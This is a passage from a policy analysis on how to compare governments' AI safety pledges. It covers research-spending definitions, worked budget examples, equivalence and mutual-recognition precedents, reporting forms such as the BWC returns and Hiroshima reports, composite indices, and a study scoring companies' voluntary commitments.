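The most careful public definition comes from ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. It counts work whose main purpose is to make AI systems do their intended jobs well in real-world conditions, "with minimal adverse side effects". Its rules of thumb draw the line like this:

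| Neighbouring field | Usually counts | Usually doesn't count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Making systems cope with unfamiliar or malicious inputs | Making systems more accurate or efficient in general |
| Ethics | Reducing bias, or building in a specific idea of fairness | Arguing about what fairness is |
| Cybersecurity | Monitoring and controlling AI systems | Using AI to detect intruders on a network |
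| Policy | Governance measures that affect how a system performs | Most research on shaping developers' incentives |

ETO says its definition is deliberately broad and that there is room for reasonable disagreement. A government worried mainly about catastrophes could exclude research on bias, which a government worried mainly about discrimination would put first. ETO also excludes research that applies AI to a separate problem, so Britain's biosecurity lab might not count if its main job is to use AI against diseases.

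### State B's £100 million

Suppose State B has now published a budget for its pledge. It contains £40 million of donated computing power valued at list price, £30 million of existing grants with a new label, £20 million for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and £10 million of new grants for alignment research.

| Counting rule | Computing | Relabelled grants | Cyber evaluation | New alignment grants | Total |
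| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, at B's own prices | £40m | £30m | £20m | £10m | £100m |
| Without relabelled money | £40m | – | £20m | £10m | £70m |
| The same, with computing at a quarter of list price | £10m | – | £20m | £10m | £40m |
| New alignment grants only | – | – | – | £10m | £10m |

B could defend the first total, and its critics could defend the last. Suppose State P spends £45 million, all of it on new alignment grants. P is behind B under the first two rules and ahead under the other two, so which state promised more depends on the rule used.

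Readers can't tell from the total alone which rule a government has used. If outsiders accepted the relabelled grants but valued the computing at a quarter of list price, B's total would again be £70 million, but made up of different items.

### How much of AI research is about safety?

Several governments have paid for safety research outside their institutes. In Britain, besides the Alignment Project, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to find mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. In 2023 America's National Science Foundation began a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, partly with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Adding these together would mix different years, definitions and sources of money.

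No official total exists for public spending on AI safety research. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to estimate the staff and spending of every organisation working on AI safety, almost entirely from public information. Its author expected MATS, a research training programme, to publish the results later that year.

The best estimates of safety's share of research count papers instead of money, and they differ widely:

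| | ETO | Conference study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety's share | About 2% | 8.3% |
| Papers covered | AI research with English titles and abstracts | Papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences |
| Period | 2018 to 2023 | 2026 so far (4.2% for 2019 to 2026 as a whole) |
| Definition | Very broad, including bias | Narrower, with fairness and truthfulness counted separately |
| Method | Software trained on articles that staff had labelled | A language model read each title and abstract |

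The first estimate is from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* and the second is from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study posted on an online forum. ETO's share is smaller even though its definition is broader. One reason is that safety research has grown quickly, from 0.3% of the conference papers in 2019. Another is probably that ETO compares safety papers with a much larger body of work, including applications of AI in fields where hardly anyone studies safety.

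ETO's count leaves out papers published only in Chinese, so it may understate China's contribution. The conference study's count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. In eight years of conference papers, it found only nine on control, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to.

The share of papers about AI safety also does not show the share of money spent on it. If a government spends £1 billion a year on AI research, 2% would be £20 million and 8.3% would be £83 million, but papers vary widely in cost. A theorist can write one with a laptop, while an experiment on a large model might cost millions.

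### Should a fixed share go to safety?

Some researchers want funders to pledge a share of their budgets instead of a sum. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* that big technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims more loosely for investment in safety research to keep pace with advances in capability.

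Pledging a share has one clear advantage over pledging a fixed sum, because a government that doubled its support for more powerful AI would also have to double its support for safety, whereas a pledge of £100 million would stay the same.

But pledging a share of AI research spending makes the accounting harder, because governments also have to agree on what counts as AI research. Suppose State B spends £900 million a year on AI research, including the programme above, and for simplicity spends the programme's whole £100 million in one year. The safety share is 11% if the whole programme counts as safety research and 1% if only the new alignment grants do. To reach a third with the same total, B would need to spend £300 million on safety. It could also reach a third without spending more on safety, by cutting its other AI research from £800 million to £200 million or by reclassifying most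 of it as health or defence research.

A third may also be more than the field can absorb. On ETO's estimate, it would mean increasing safety's share roughly seventeenfold. There aren't enough experienced researchers to do that quickly, so funders would be tempted to fill the gap by relabelling other work as safety research. A smaller share that rose each year would be more realistic.

### Would Frascati definitions and purpose markers help?

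The OECD's *Frascati Manual* defines research and development as work that is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Most rich countries use this definition for their official statistics, so governments could adopt it for AI safety without negotiating a new one.

Using the manual's definition would settle some of the argument over B's cyber evaluation, because the manual doesn't count routine testing as research, however useful it is. If B spends £12 million running existing tests on new models and £8 million inventing better tests, only the £8 million counts.

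The manual doesn't separate safety research from other AI research. Governments classify their research budgets by broad objectives such as health, energy and defence, none of which is AI safety. They would have to add a purpose marker like the one for climate, scoring projects 2 if they are mainly about safety, 1 if they are partly about it, and 0 otherwise.

Donors apply the climate markers to their own projects and choose what percentage of the funding to count, and Kowalzig and colleagues say it is well documented that donors have been too generous in doing both. To avoid the same problem, an AI version should fix the percentages in advance, perhaps at 100% for a score of 2 and 50% for a score of 1. Researchers from other countries could check a random sample of the grants each year.

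Suppose B's relabelled grants score 1 and everything else scores 2, and that the computing is worth £10 million at the price a large customer would pay. B's safety research then comes to £43 million: £10 million of computing, £15 million of the relabelled grants, £8 million of cyber research and £10 million of alignment grants. £28 million of this is new. If the computing came from a company, £18 million is new public money.

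Officials would still argue about individual projects, and governments could disagree about whether the definition should include bias. But the method would break the £100 million into a few published figures that outsiders could compare with P's £45 million, and B would have to justify any claim to credit for the other £57 million.

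## Can governments compare unlike rules without a common unit?

Definitions and purpose markers can make two sums of money comparable, but they don't help compare a sum of money with a testing law. Without a shared unit, one government can still judge whether another's rules achieve the same purpose as its own, or all governments can fill in the same form.

### Three ways to accept another country's work

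Suppose State S requires an independent laboratory to test every frontier model before release. State T lets developers run the tests themselves and sends inspectors to watch. A developer in T wants to sell its model in S without repeating the tests, and S could agree to this in three ways:

- **Equivalence:** S examines T's rules and finds that they achieve the same purpose as its own, although they differ. S can decide this alone, and T need not return the favour.
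- **Mutual recognition of rules:** S and T agree that a model that is legal to sell in one is legal to sell in the other. Australia and New Zealand have done this for most goods since 1998, so shops in New Zealand can sell an Australian product that doesn't meet New Zealand's own standards.
- **Mutual recognition of certificates:** S and T keep their own rules, but each lets approved laboratories in the other country check whether a model meets them.

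Recognising certificates requires the least trust, because the developer in T must still meet S's rules. S only has to believe that T's laboratories can apply them properly.

### Data protection and the Schrems cases

European law restricts sending personal data abroad. If the European Commission decides that a country protects data adequately, companies can send data there almost as freely as within the EU. The Commission first studies the country's privacy law, its regulator and its government's access to data, and may negotiate changes. It then drafts a decision. National data-protection regulators give an opinion on the draft, and member states vote on it. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

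These assessments are slow. By the end of 2025, 25 years after the first decisions, the list had only 15 countries and territories. Japan's assessment took about two years and South Korea's nearly five. Japan also had to adopt extra rules for European data.

The Commission has approved three arrangements with the United States, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two of them. Under the first, Safe Harbour (2000), American companies declared that they followed a set of privacy principles, and American regulators could punish those that broke them. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, and Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was exposing his data to it. The court ruled in 2015 that "adequate" protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though a country could achieve it by different means. It struck down Safe Harbour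 because the Commission had never established that American law limited the government's access to the data, and because Europeans had no legal remedy.

The second arrangement, Privacy Shield, began in 2016 and added an ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance. More than 5,000 companies were using it when the court struck it down in 2020. The court found that American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies.

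In both cases, the companies' promises were less of a problem than their government's powers. An AI testing law could fail in the same way if T had excellent rules for developers but another law let its security services block the publication of any result.

The third arrangement dates from 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, though the challenger appealed. The court judged the Commission's decision on the facts as they stood in 2023. By the time it ruled, President Trump had removed three members of an American privacy oversight board that the Commission had relied on, leaving the board without a quorum. A court can therefore uphold a finding of equivalence after some of the evidence for it has gone out of date.

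### Financial services

For each financial activity, such as rating bonds or clearing derivatives, the European Commission decides separately whether another country's rules are equivalent to the EU's. Dozens of provisions in separate laws give it this power, and by July 2019 it had made more than 280 such decisions, covering over 30 countries. The same approach would suit AI rules, because a country could have strong incident reporting but weak testing.

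A country can lose its equivalence status without changing its own rules. In 2019 the European Commission withdrew equivalence for credit rating agencies from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, because the EU had tightened its rules and those countries' rules no longer matched.

Some equivalence decisions have had little to do with the quality of the rules. The Commission recognised Swiss stock exchanges for only a year from January 2018, extended this by six months, and then let it lapse when talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland stalled, although Swiss supervision had not suddenly worsened. In 2020 the Commission sent Britain 28 questionnaires, at a time when British financial rules were still nearly identical to the EU's. By the end of the post-Brexit transition it had granted equivalence in only two areas, both temporarily, saying it needed to know how far Britain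 planned to diverge. It was fair to ask about future rules, but doing so meant that equivalence was never purely a comparison of the rules in force.

### Agreements on conformity assessment

Under an agreement on conformity assessment (checking that a product meets the rules), each government nominates laboratories it considers competent to test against the other's rules. The other government accepts them or objects. An accepted laboratory can then certify products for export, and the importing country doesn't test them again.

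The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered six sectors. The parts on telecommunications equipment and recreational boats worked, but those on electrical safety and medical devices never did. The part on inspections of medicine factories made no progress until 2014, when officials began observing each other's inspectorates at work. The American regulator then approved the EU's 28 national inspectorates one by one, finishing in July 2019.

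All three precedents needed a purpose to compare against, evidence of what happens in practice, and some way to review and end the arrangement:

| | Data protection | Financial services | Product testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard of comparison | Protection essentially equivalent to the EU's | The aims of each separate law | The importing country's own rules |
| Evidence | A working regulator and courts that individuals can use | Effective supervision and cooperation between supervisors | The competence of each laboratory or inspectorate |
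| Review | At least every four years | Continuing, often with no fixed date | Either side can challenge a laboratory |
| How it can end | The Commission repeals it or a court strikes it down | The Commission withdraws it or lets it lapse | Either side suspends a laboratory or sector |
| Time taken | Two years for Japan | Nearly three years for American derivatives clearing, from a joint plan in 2013 | 21 years for medicines |

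### What AI laws already allow

Under the EU AI Act, a body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that certifies products under European law. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, the foreign body must meet the same requirements as a European one or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, supports recognising the results of competent bodies wherever they are.

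This would make little difference to frontier models, because Article 39 belongs to the postponed rules on high-risk systems, and the rules on general-purpose models are in another chapter. The EU has also been slow to designate its own testers, as consultations by the European Commission revealed.

California's SB 53 contains a true equivalence clause, but only for incident reporting. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and whose purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of California's. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

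The clause handles enforcement neatly. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it has broken California's law, so California doesn't have to trust Washington to punish anyone. (It also means that California can safely designate a guidance document, which would otherwise bind nobody.)

But the office would still have to compare unlike rules. Suppose a federal regulation required reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but didn't cover incidents during a company's internal use of its models. The regulation would be stricter on time and laxer on scope, and the law has no rule for weighing one against the other. California could also miss some incidents, because the federal standard need not require developers to report to the state. The state's published count might then fall in a year when incidents rose. The clause covers only federal standards,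 so a report to Brussels could not replace one to California.

No two AI safety institutes appear to have publicly agreed to accept each other's evaluations in place of their own. Their joint exercises have compared methods, roughly the stage the medicines inspectors reached in 2014. The next step could be just as narrow. For example, Canada might announce that it will accept the British institute's cyber evaluations for two years, provided that Canadian staff can observe one test in five and read the full results.

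Such an agreement wouldn't need a worldwide goal for AI safety. Canada would only have to state its own purpose, for instance that no model able to attack a power grid by itself should go on sale before an independent examination. Evidence of enforcement would be harder to find, because most AI laws are too new to have much of a record and the American cyber test is classified. The agreement would also need a review every year instead of every four, and again whenever either institute substantially changed its methods.

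### The biological weapons returns

The second method is a common reporting form. The Paris rulebook uses one for climate pledges, but the Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer parallel to AI safety because it has no unit like the tonne and no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Six forms now cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The forms are due by 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year.

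No more than half the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed confidence-building returns in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*, for which Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts and officials. One reason is that the parties called the returns "politically binding" but still disagree about whether this means they have to file. The number of returns rose to 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the parties, according to CBW Events (2025). By 12 September 2025, another 108 had arrived from the 189 parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

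Daniel Feakes, who leads that small unit, said at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) that the number of parties that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. He credited this largely to outreach, including 55 training events since 2022, and warned that the progress could reverse if the voluntary donations funding it ended. An AI reporting scheme should budget for similar help, because the first report takes by far the most work.

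#### What the returns made comparable

The returns let a government compare the same information for each country that files, such as whether it has a biodefence programme and which laws it has passed. Officials also told Shearer and colleagues that filling in the forms taught them about their own countries, because the information was spread across many ministries and laboratories. An AI form could similarly help a government that doesn't know which of its agencies test models.

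But countries interpret the terms differently, including "biodefence" itself. Suppose two countries have identical laboratories. One counts only the two that its army runs, and the other also counts seven civilian ones that study dangerous diseases. The first would report two laboratories and the second nine, and a reader might wrongly suspect the second country of running a large secret programme. Nobody has the job of resolving such differences. The support unit can publish statistics on which countries have filed returns, but it has neither the mandate nor the staff to analyse the contents.

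Few governments make these comparisons themselves. In a survey of about 60 national officials that Feakes described, only 7% regularly read other countries' returns, and 59% never or hardly ever did. Just over half spent at least two weeks preparing their own. If two weeks were typical, 113 returns would take one person more than four years to prepare. Outsiders can't make up for the lack of official readers, because 65% of the 2025 returns were open only to other parties. Still, more than three-quarters of the officials surveyed saw value in discussing the returns collectively.

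Feakes also stressed that the returns were never meant for assessing compliance. A country with a secret weapons programme could file its return on time every April without mentioning the programme.

The forms have hardly changed since 1991, apart from minor revisions in 2011, although biology has advanced. Any change needs consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes talks in August at which Russia was still pressing for consideration of its proposal on overseas military laboratories. Some of the experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought that proposal was politically motivated. Delegates at the talks also lost time over the word "biannually" in an older English text on a different report. It could mean twice a year or every two years, and the first reading would require four times as many reports. Governments drafting an AI form should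 let a technical committee revise it by majority vote, or it will be obsolete within a few years.

### The Hiroshima Process reports

The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the G7 ministers commended in May 2026, uses a form for organisations, not governments, to fill in. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the form's questions follow the 11 actions in a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They cover topics such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and labels AI-generated content. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says one aim is to let outsiders compare how organisations manage risk.

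All the reports are public, which is an advantage over the biological weapons returns. A reader can put OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the same question side by side. A second version of the questionnaire, launched in May 2026, has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. OECD (2026) says it is also simpler for small businesses.

The OECD's list had 60 reports by 19 November 2026, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Some organisations had reported in both years. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral AI was among those without one.

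The list would be a poor way to rank countries. France had ten reports in 2026, against eight from Japan and seven from the United States. But the American reports came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while the French reports included one from the Paris transport operator RATP and none from a developer of frontier models. A South Korean preparatory school has reported twice, and no Chinese organisation appears on the list.

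The OECD doesn't check the answers before publishing them, and warns that taking part does not establish "equivalence to" any other framework. The form makes the topics comparable, and a careful reader may notice that one answer is vaguer than another. Readers could compare how thoroughly developers test their models only if the form required figures and somebody checked a sample of them.

Neither form shows which country has promised more, but governments could still use the answers to help judge whether their rules are equivalent. If T had already described its inspections, staff and penalties on a standard form, S would have less need to send T 28 questionnaires.

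### Is a judgement between two countries enough?

The most serious objection to equivalence is that politics can influence the decision. A government that wants concessions on trade or migration can withhold recognition from a country with good rules, as happened to the Swiss exchanges. It can also be too generous to an important partner. The Commission approved a third American arrangement after losing twice in court, and a small country might not have got as many chances. Published criteria and written reasons would help, since they give critics and courts something to test a decision against. The Schrems cases were possible only because the law stated a standard and an individual could challenge the Commission.

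The method also favours large markets. Japan wrote extra rules to satisfy the EU because its companies wanted access to European data. If the EU judged AI rules in the same way, smaller countries would have good reason to copy European law, even where it suited them badly. That might raise standards, but "equivalent" would then mean little more than "similar to EU law".

If each of the ten founding members of the institutes' network judged the other nine, they would need to make 90 decisions, or 270 if they judged testing, incident reporting and security separately. They couldn't safely infer one decision from others. If Canada accepts British tests and Britain accepts Kenyan ones, Canada shouldn't necessarily accept Kenyan tests, because Britain may have required less than Canada would. Governments also can't add the decisions up. Each is a yes or a no, so two countries that both pass could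 still differ widely.

One argument for comparing rules without a common unit is that much practical cooperation doesn't need a total or a ranking. An official in Ottawa deciding whether to rely on a British test only needs to know whether it is good enough for Canada. Accepting other countries' tests also helps developers. If five countries each required their own 30-day test, one after another, a model would wait 150 days for release, compared with 30 if they accepted one another's tests. The shorter wait would give developers a reason to support testing, and governments could use the time they saved to test models that nobody had examined.

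This is convincing for deciding whose work to rely on. It can't show whether all the world's pledges together are adequate.

Recognition also carries a risk that comparison alone doesn't, because one tester's mistake affects everyone who relies on that tester. A German certification body approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. Surgeons had used the implants in dozens of countries by the time French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

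Letting developers choose their tester would make this worse. Suppose institutes in four countries would each catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, and a fifth would catch it 60% of the time. If all five accept each other's results, a developer that picks the fifth has a 40% chance of getting the model into every country. Governments could avoid this by assigning the tester and keeping the right to run a second test whenever they doubted the first.

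## Can indices and independent trackers rank unlike pledges?

A government deciding whether to rely on another's tests needs only a yes or no, but voters and journalists usually want to know which country is doing the most. A composite index provides such a ranking by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators into a single score for each country. Several organisations already rank countries on AI this way, but none of the main indices was designed to compare safety pledges.

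### How to build an index

Suppose States A, B and C have each promised to test models and fund safety research. To rank them, an analyst first chooses indicators, in this case the number of models tested each year and the money spent. Anything she leaves out, such as whether a state publishes its results, can't affect the ranking.

She then has to put models and pounds on the same scale. World Economic Forum's *Appendices Energy Transition Index 2026* (2026), which explains an index of national energy systems, uses a common formula:

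score = (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)

The best country gets 1 (or 100, if the analyst multiplies by 100) and the worst gets 0. Suppose that in a larger group of countries the figures range from 0 to 20 models and from £0 to £100 million.

| | Models tested | Testing score | Spending | Spending score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 18 | 0.9 | £20m | 0.2 |
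| B | 10 | 0.5 | £50m | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | £80m | 0.8 |

Finally, she weights and combines the two scores. She could use an ordinary average, with equal or unequal weights, or a geometric mean, which for two equally weighted scores is the square root of their product. A's geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.42.

| Method | A | B | C | First place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A |
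| Average, 30% testing and 70% spending | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 | C |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B |

Each state wins once, although none of them has changed its pledge.

### Weights as exchange rates

Under equal weights, testing one more model raises a state's score by 0.025, and so does spending another £5 million. The analyst has therefore treated one test as equivalent to £5 million of spending, whether or not she meant to. If testing is weighted at 30% and spending at 70%, one test is equivalent to about £2.1 million.

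The amount of spending that counts as equal to one test also depends on the ends of the scale. If another country joins the index and spends £200 million, every other country's spending score halves and a test becomes equivalent to £10 million. That country's entry would break the tie between B and C under equal weights, putting B ahead by 0.375 to 0.30.

With a geometric mean, the exchange rate depends on what a state already does. A is strong on testing and weak on spending, so another £10 million would raise its score by about 0.095, while two more tests would add 0.023. This favours balanced states like B. An ordinary average could never put B first in this example, because A leads if testing has more than about 46% of the weight and C leads if it has less. A geometric mean makes sense if testing and research are of little use without each other, as in a mild version of the weakest-link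 rule. But a state that scores zero on either indicator gets zero overall, which is harsh on a small country that funds excellent research but has no institute.

No experiment can show which weights are right, because they express a view about what matters. An analyst can at least publish them, so that a government ranked last can dispute the weight given to a test instead of the analyst's motives.

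### What the country indices measure

Five indices get most of the attention. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which assesses how well a government could use AI to benefit the public. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six pillars, including policy capacity and infrastructure, according to Credit Libanais. The Global Index on Responsible AI is about human rights. Its second edition covers laws, their implementation and the work of civil society in 135 countries, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

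The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaigning research group in Washington, rates how far national AI policies fit democratic values. The latest edition sorts 90 countries into five tiers using 12 metrics, according to a talk by CAIDP's director in May (Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*). The AGILE Index, produced by a group of Beijing institutes, is based on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures the strength of a country's AI sector, including research, investment and infrastructure, and lets users set their own weights.

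China's results show how much the choice of subject matters:

| Index | Subject | China's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGILE, 2025 | Governance relative to development | 1st of 40 |
| Stanford's vibrancy tool, 2025 | Strength of the AI sector | 2nd |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | Government readiness to use AI | 6th of 195 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | Human rights | 28th of 135 at best |
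| CAIDP, 2026 | Democratic values | Fourth tier of five |

*Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) is the source for China's sixth place. The 28th place is a best case because the published extracts from the responsible AI index name 27 countries with higher scores, including Nigeria and the Kyrgyz Republic. These results don't contradict one another, because each index gives a different weight to China's large AI industry, its many rules for that industry and the little room citizens have to object to either.

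Very little in any of the five would help compare safety pledges. CAIDP's 12 metrics include endorsing the OECD's AI principles, having an independent agency and letting the public take part in policy, but none is about testing models or preventing catastrophes. The responsible AI index has a dimension called Trust and Safety, but that also covers harms such as AI-generated misinformation. Zeng and colleagues count research papers on AI safety and security, and they lower a country's score for its exposure to AI risks, including recorded incidents, so a government could lose points by improving its incident reporting.

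The AGILE rules on legislation are also awkward for comparing safety commitments. A country gets 100 points for a comprehensive national AI law in force, 50 for a draft and none otherwise. State laws don't count, so the United States gets no points on this indicator for California's SB 53, while each EU member in the index can get 100 for the same AI Act.

### How Climate Action Tracker judges adequacy

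An index compares countries with one another, so it can't show whether even the top-ranked country is doing enough. Climate Action Tracker, which two research organisations run independently of governments, instead assesses about 40 countries against the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It uses five ratings, from "1.5°C compatible" to "critically insufficient".

Its analysts first convert a country's target into tonnes and estimate where its current policies will lead. They then compare the target with two benchmarks. The first is a modelled domestic pathway. The analysts use computer models to find low-cost ways for the world to stay within a given temperature limit, and work out how much each country would emit. The second is the country's fair share. Published studies divide the world's remaining emissions according to wealth, past emissions, equal emissions per person and other principles,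 which gives a wide range for each country. The analysts choose levels within these ranges so that total emissions would stay within the temperature limit if every country's target were equally demanding.

State D from the climate example promised to emit 70 million tonnes in 2035. Suppose its modelled pathway allows 60 million tonnes if warming is to stay below 2 degrees, and 85 million for 3 degrees. D's target is then rated "insufficient" because it falls between those two levels. But D is rich, so its fair share might be only 40 million tonnes for 2 degrees, 65 million for 3 and 95 million for 4. By that benchmark, the same target is "highly insufficient". D could close the gap by cutting more at home or by paying for cuts in poorer countries.

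| Step | Does it need a temperature goal? | Could an AI tracker do it now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convert the target into tonnes | No, but it needs a common unit | Not for most pledges |
| Check whether current policies will meet the target | No | Yes, if the pledge is specific |
| Find a global pathway | Yes | No |
| Divide the pathway among countries by cost | Yes | No |
| Divide the remaining emissions fairly | Yes | No |
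| Rate the target against each benchmark | Yes | No |

Disagreement about fairness need not prevent a tracker from rating pledges. Governments have never agreed on how to share out emissions, and the climate tracker manages by using the whole range of published views. But a tracker also needs a total to divide. If an AI tracker proposed that rich countries pay for safety research in proportion to their GDP, it couldn't work out how much each should pay without knowing how much research the world needs.

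An independent tracker could instead choose its own goal, such as requiring an independent test before any frontier model is released to the public. It could then count the models a country had released without such a test, and call the country's pledge insufficient if there were any. This judgement would be useful and wouldn't require a treaty, but it would carry less authority than a climate rating. Climate Action Tracker holds governments to a temperature goal that they accepted in Paris. A minister could dismiss the AI rating as one organisation's opinion about what safety requires, and a tracker with a different goal might rate the same country as excellent.

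### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

Checking whether parties have done what they said they would is easier than ranking unlike pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the American government. Fifteen of the companies made them in 2023, and Apple did so in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations.

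The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

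The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where most companies scored zero. The paper acknowledges that a company might protect its weights well without saying so publicly, so a zero indicates a lack of public evidence, not necessarily a broken promise.

Some of the scoring is generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they didn't generate audio or images. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government consortium.

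Even this careful study shows that rankings are fragile. Google scores 77% and Microsoft 73% when all 30 indicators count equally. But each commitment has between two and seven indicators, and if the eight commitments count equally instead, Microsoft leads by 74% to 72%. Palantir's overall score is either 37% or 47% depending on a single entry, because the study gives it no points for weight security in one passage and all three in its results table.

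#### What changes when the subject is a state

The biggest difference is that the 16 companies made the same promises, while under pledge and review each state writes its own. If a tracker scored each state on its own promises, a state that made one easy promise and kept it would get 100%, and a state that kept eight of ten difficult promises would get 80%. A score for keeping promises is still worth publishing, but it shouldn't be presented as a measure of who promised more.

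Giving countries points for commitments that don't apply to them would distort a ranking. A country with no frontier developers, for example, could get full marks for supervising all of them. Marking such items "not applicable" and showing how many remain would be better, because readers could then see whether a score of 100% covers twenty items or two.

An index of governments would also need different evidence from an index of companies. Wang and colleagues thought it fair to use only companies' own disclosures because each company controls what it publishes. Governments publish more, but their information is scattered across ministries and budget papers, and some is secret. If only public evidence counted, the American government would get no credit for the NSA's classified tests. Parliaments, auditors and courts can often supply evidence that a government would prefer to keep quiet. A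 tracker should use that evidence, even though this makes open countries easier to criticise than closed ones.

### Do indices do more good than harm?

Some defenders of indices value them more for the gaps they reveal than for the ranking. World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) makes this argument about indices like AGILE, which can show, for example, that a country has a strong strategy but weak enforcement. The responsible AI index reveals such gaps well. It found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had a relevant framework. It also found that 58% of countries had some framework on transparency, but only 18% required the government to disclose its own AI systems.

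Scores can also prompt disclosure. If an index gives zero for undisclosed practices, a company or ministry can raise its score by publishing what it already does. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that an earlier index of technology companies' respect for users' rights gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. The effect doesn't always last. Another index has scored AI developers on transparency since 2023, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) reports that transparency improved at first but declined in 2025.

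A government can lose its incentive to publish data if analysts fill in missing figures with estimates. When Zeng and colleagues lack a figure, they may use the country's scores on related indicators. Suppose a government averages 70 on those indicators but knows its testing would score 20. It would get a higher score by publishing nothing, because the analysts would then give it a 70.

#### False precision

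Norway scores 74.66 and Italy 72.71 on the responsible AI index, but the choice of method could easily explain so small a gap. The Netherlands ranked first in the first edition (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024) and fifth in the second. Some of that drop may be real, but the method also changed. As LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) explains, the first edition adjusted countries' results using general ratings of matters such as corruption and free expression. The second edition distinguishes more sharply between having a policy and carrying it out.

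A good remedy is to show how much the ranks vary with the method of calculation. The European Commission's research centre audits the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of national innovation, by recalculating it with different methods. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) publishes the resulting confidence intervals beside the ranks, so readers can see whether a country ranked tenth could also have ranked eighth or thirteenth.

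#### Points for paper policies

Indices tend to count strategies because a strategy is much easier to find than a competent inspector. Zeng and colleagues give 100 points to any country that has published one. All 40 countries have, so the indicator doesn't distinguish between them. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Oxford Insights gave Egypt a perfect 100 for policy capacity, level with Britain, Australia and Serbia, but ranked it 51st overall. In a talk, Rotenberg even credits Canada, which is in CAIDP's top tier, with having "advanced" an AI bill that failed to pass.

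The second edition of the responsible AI index is an improvement because it covers budgets, monitoring and working institutions as well as documents. That takes far more work, and the publisher hired an expert in each of the 135 countries.

#### Who pays, and who chooses the indicators

Chinese national and municipal science programmes paid for the AGILE Index that put China first. This is a reason for caution, but other rankings weaken the case for bias. The previous edition put the United States first, and so did a different Chinese index this July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). The responsible AI index received money from the British and Canadian governments. It ranked Britain seventh, but Canada scored 55, well behind Brazil and Chile.

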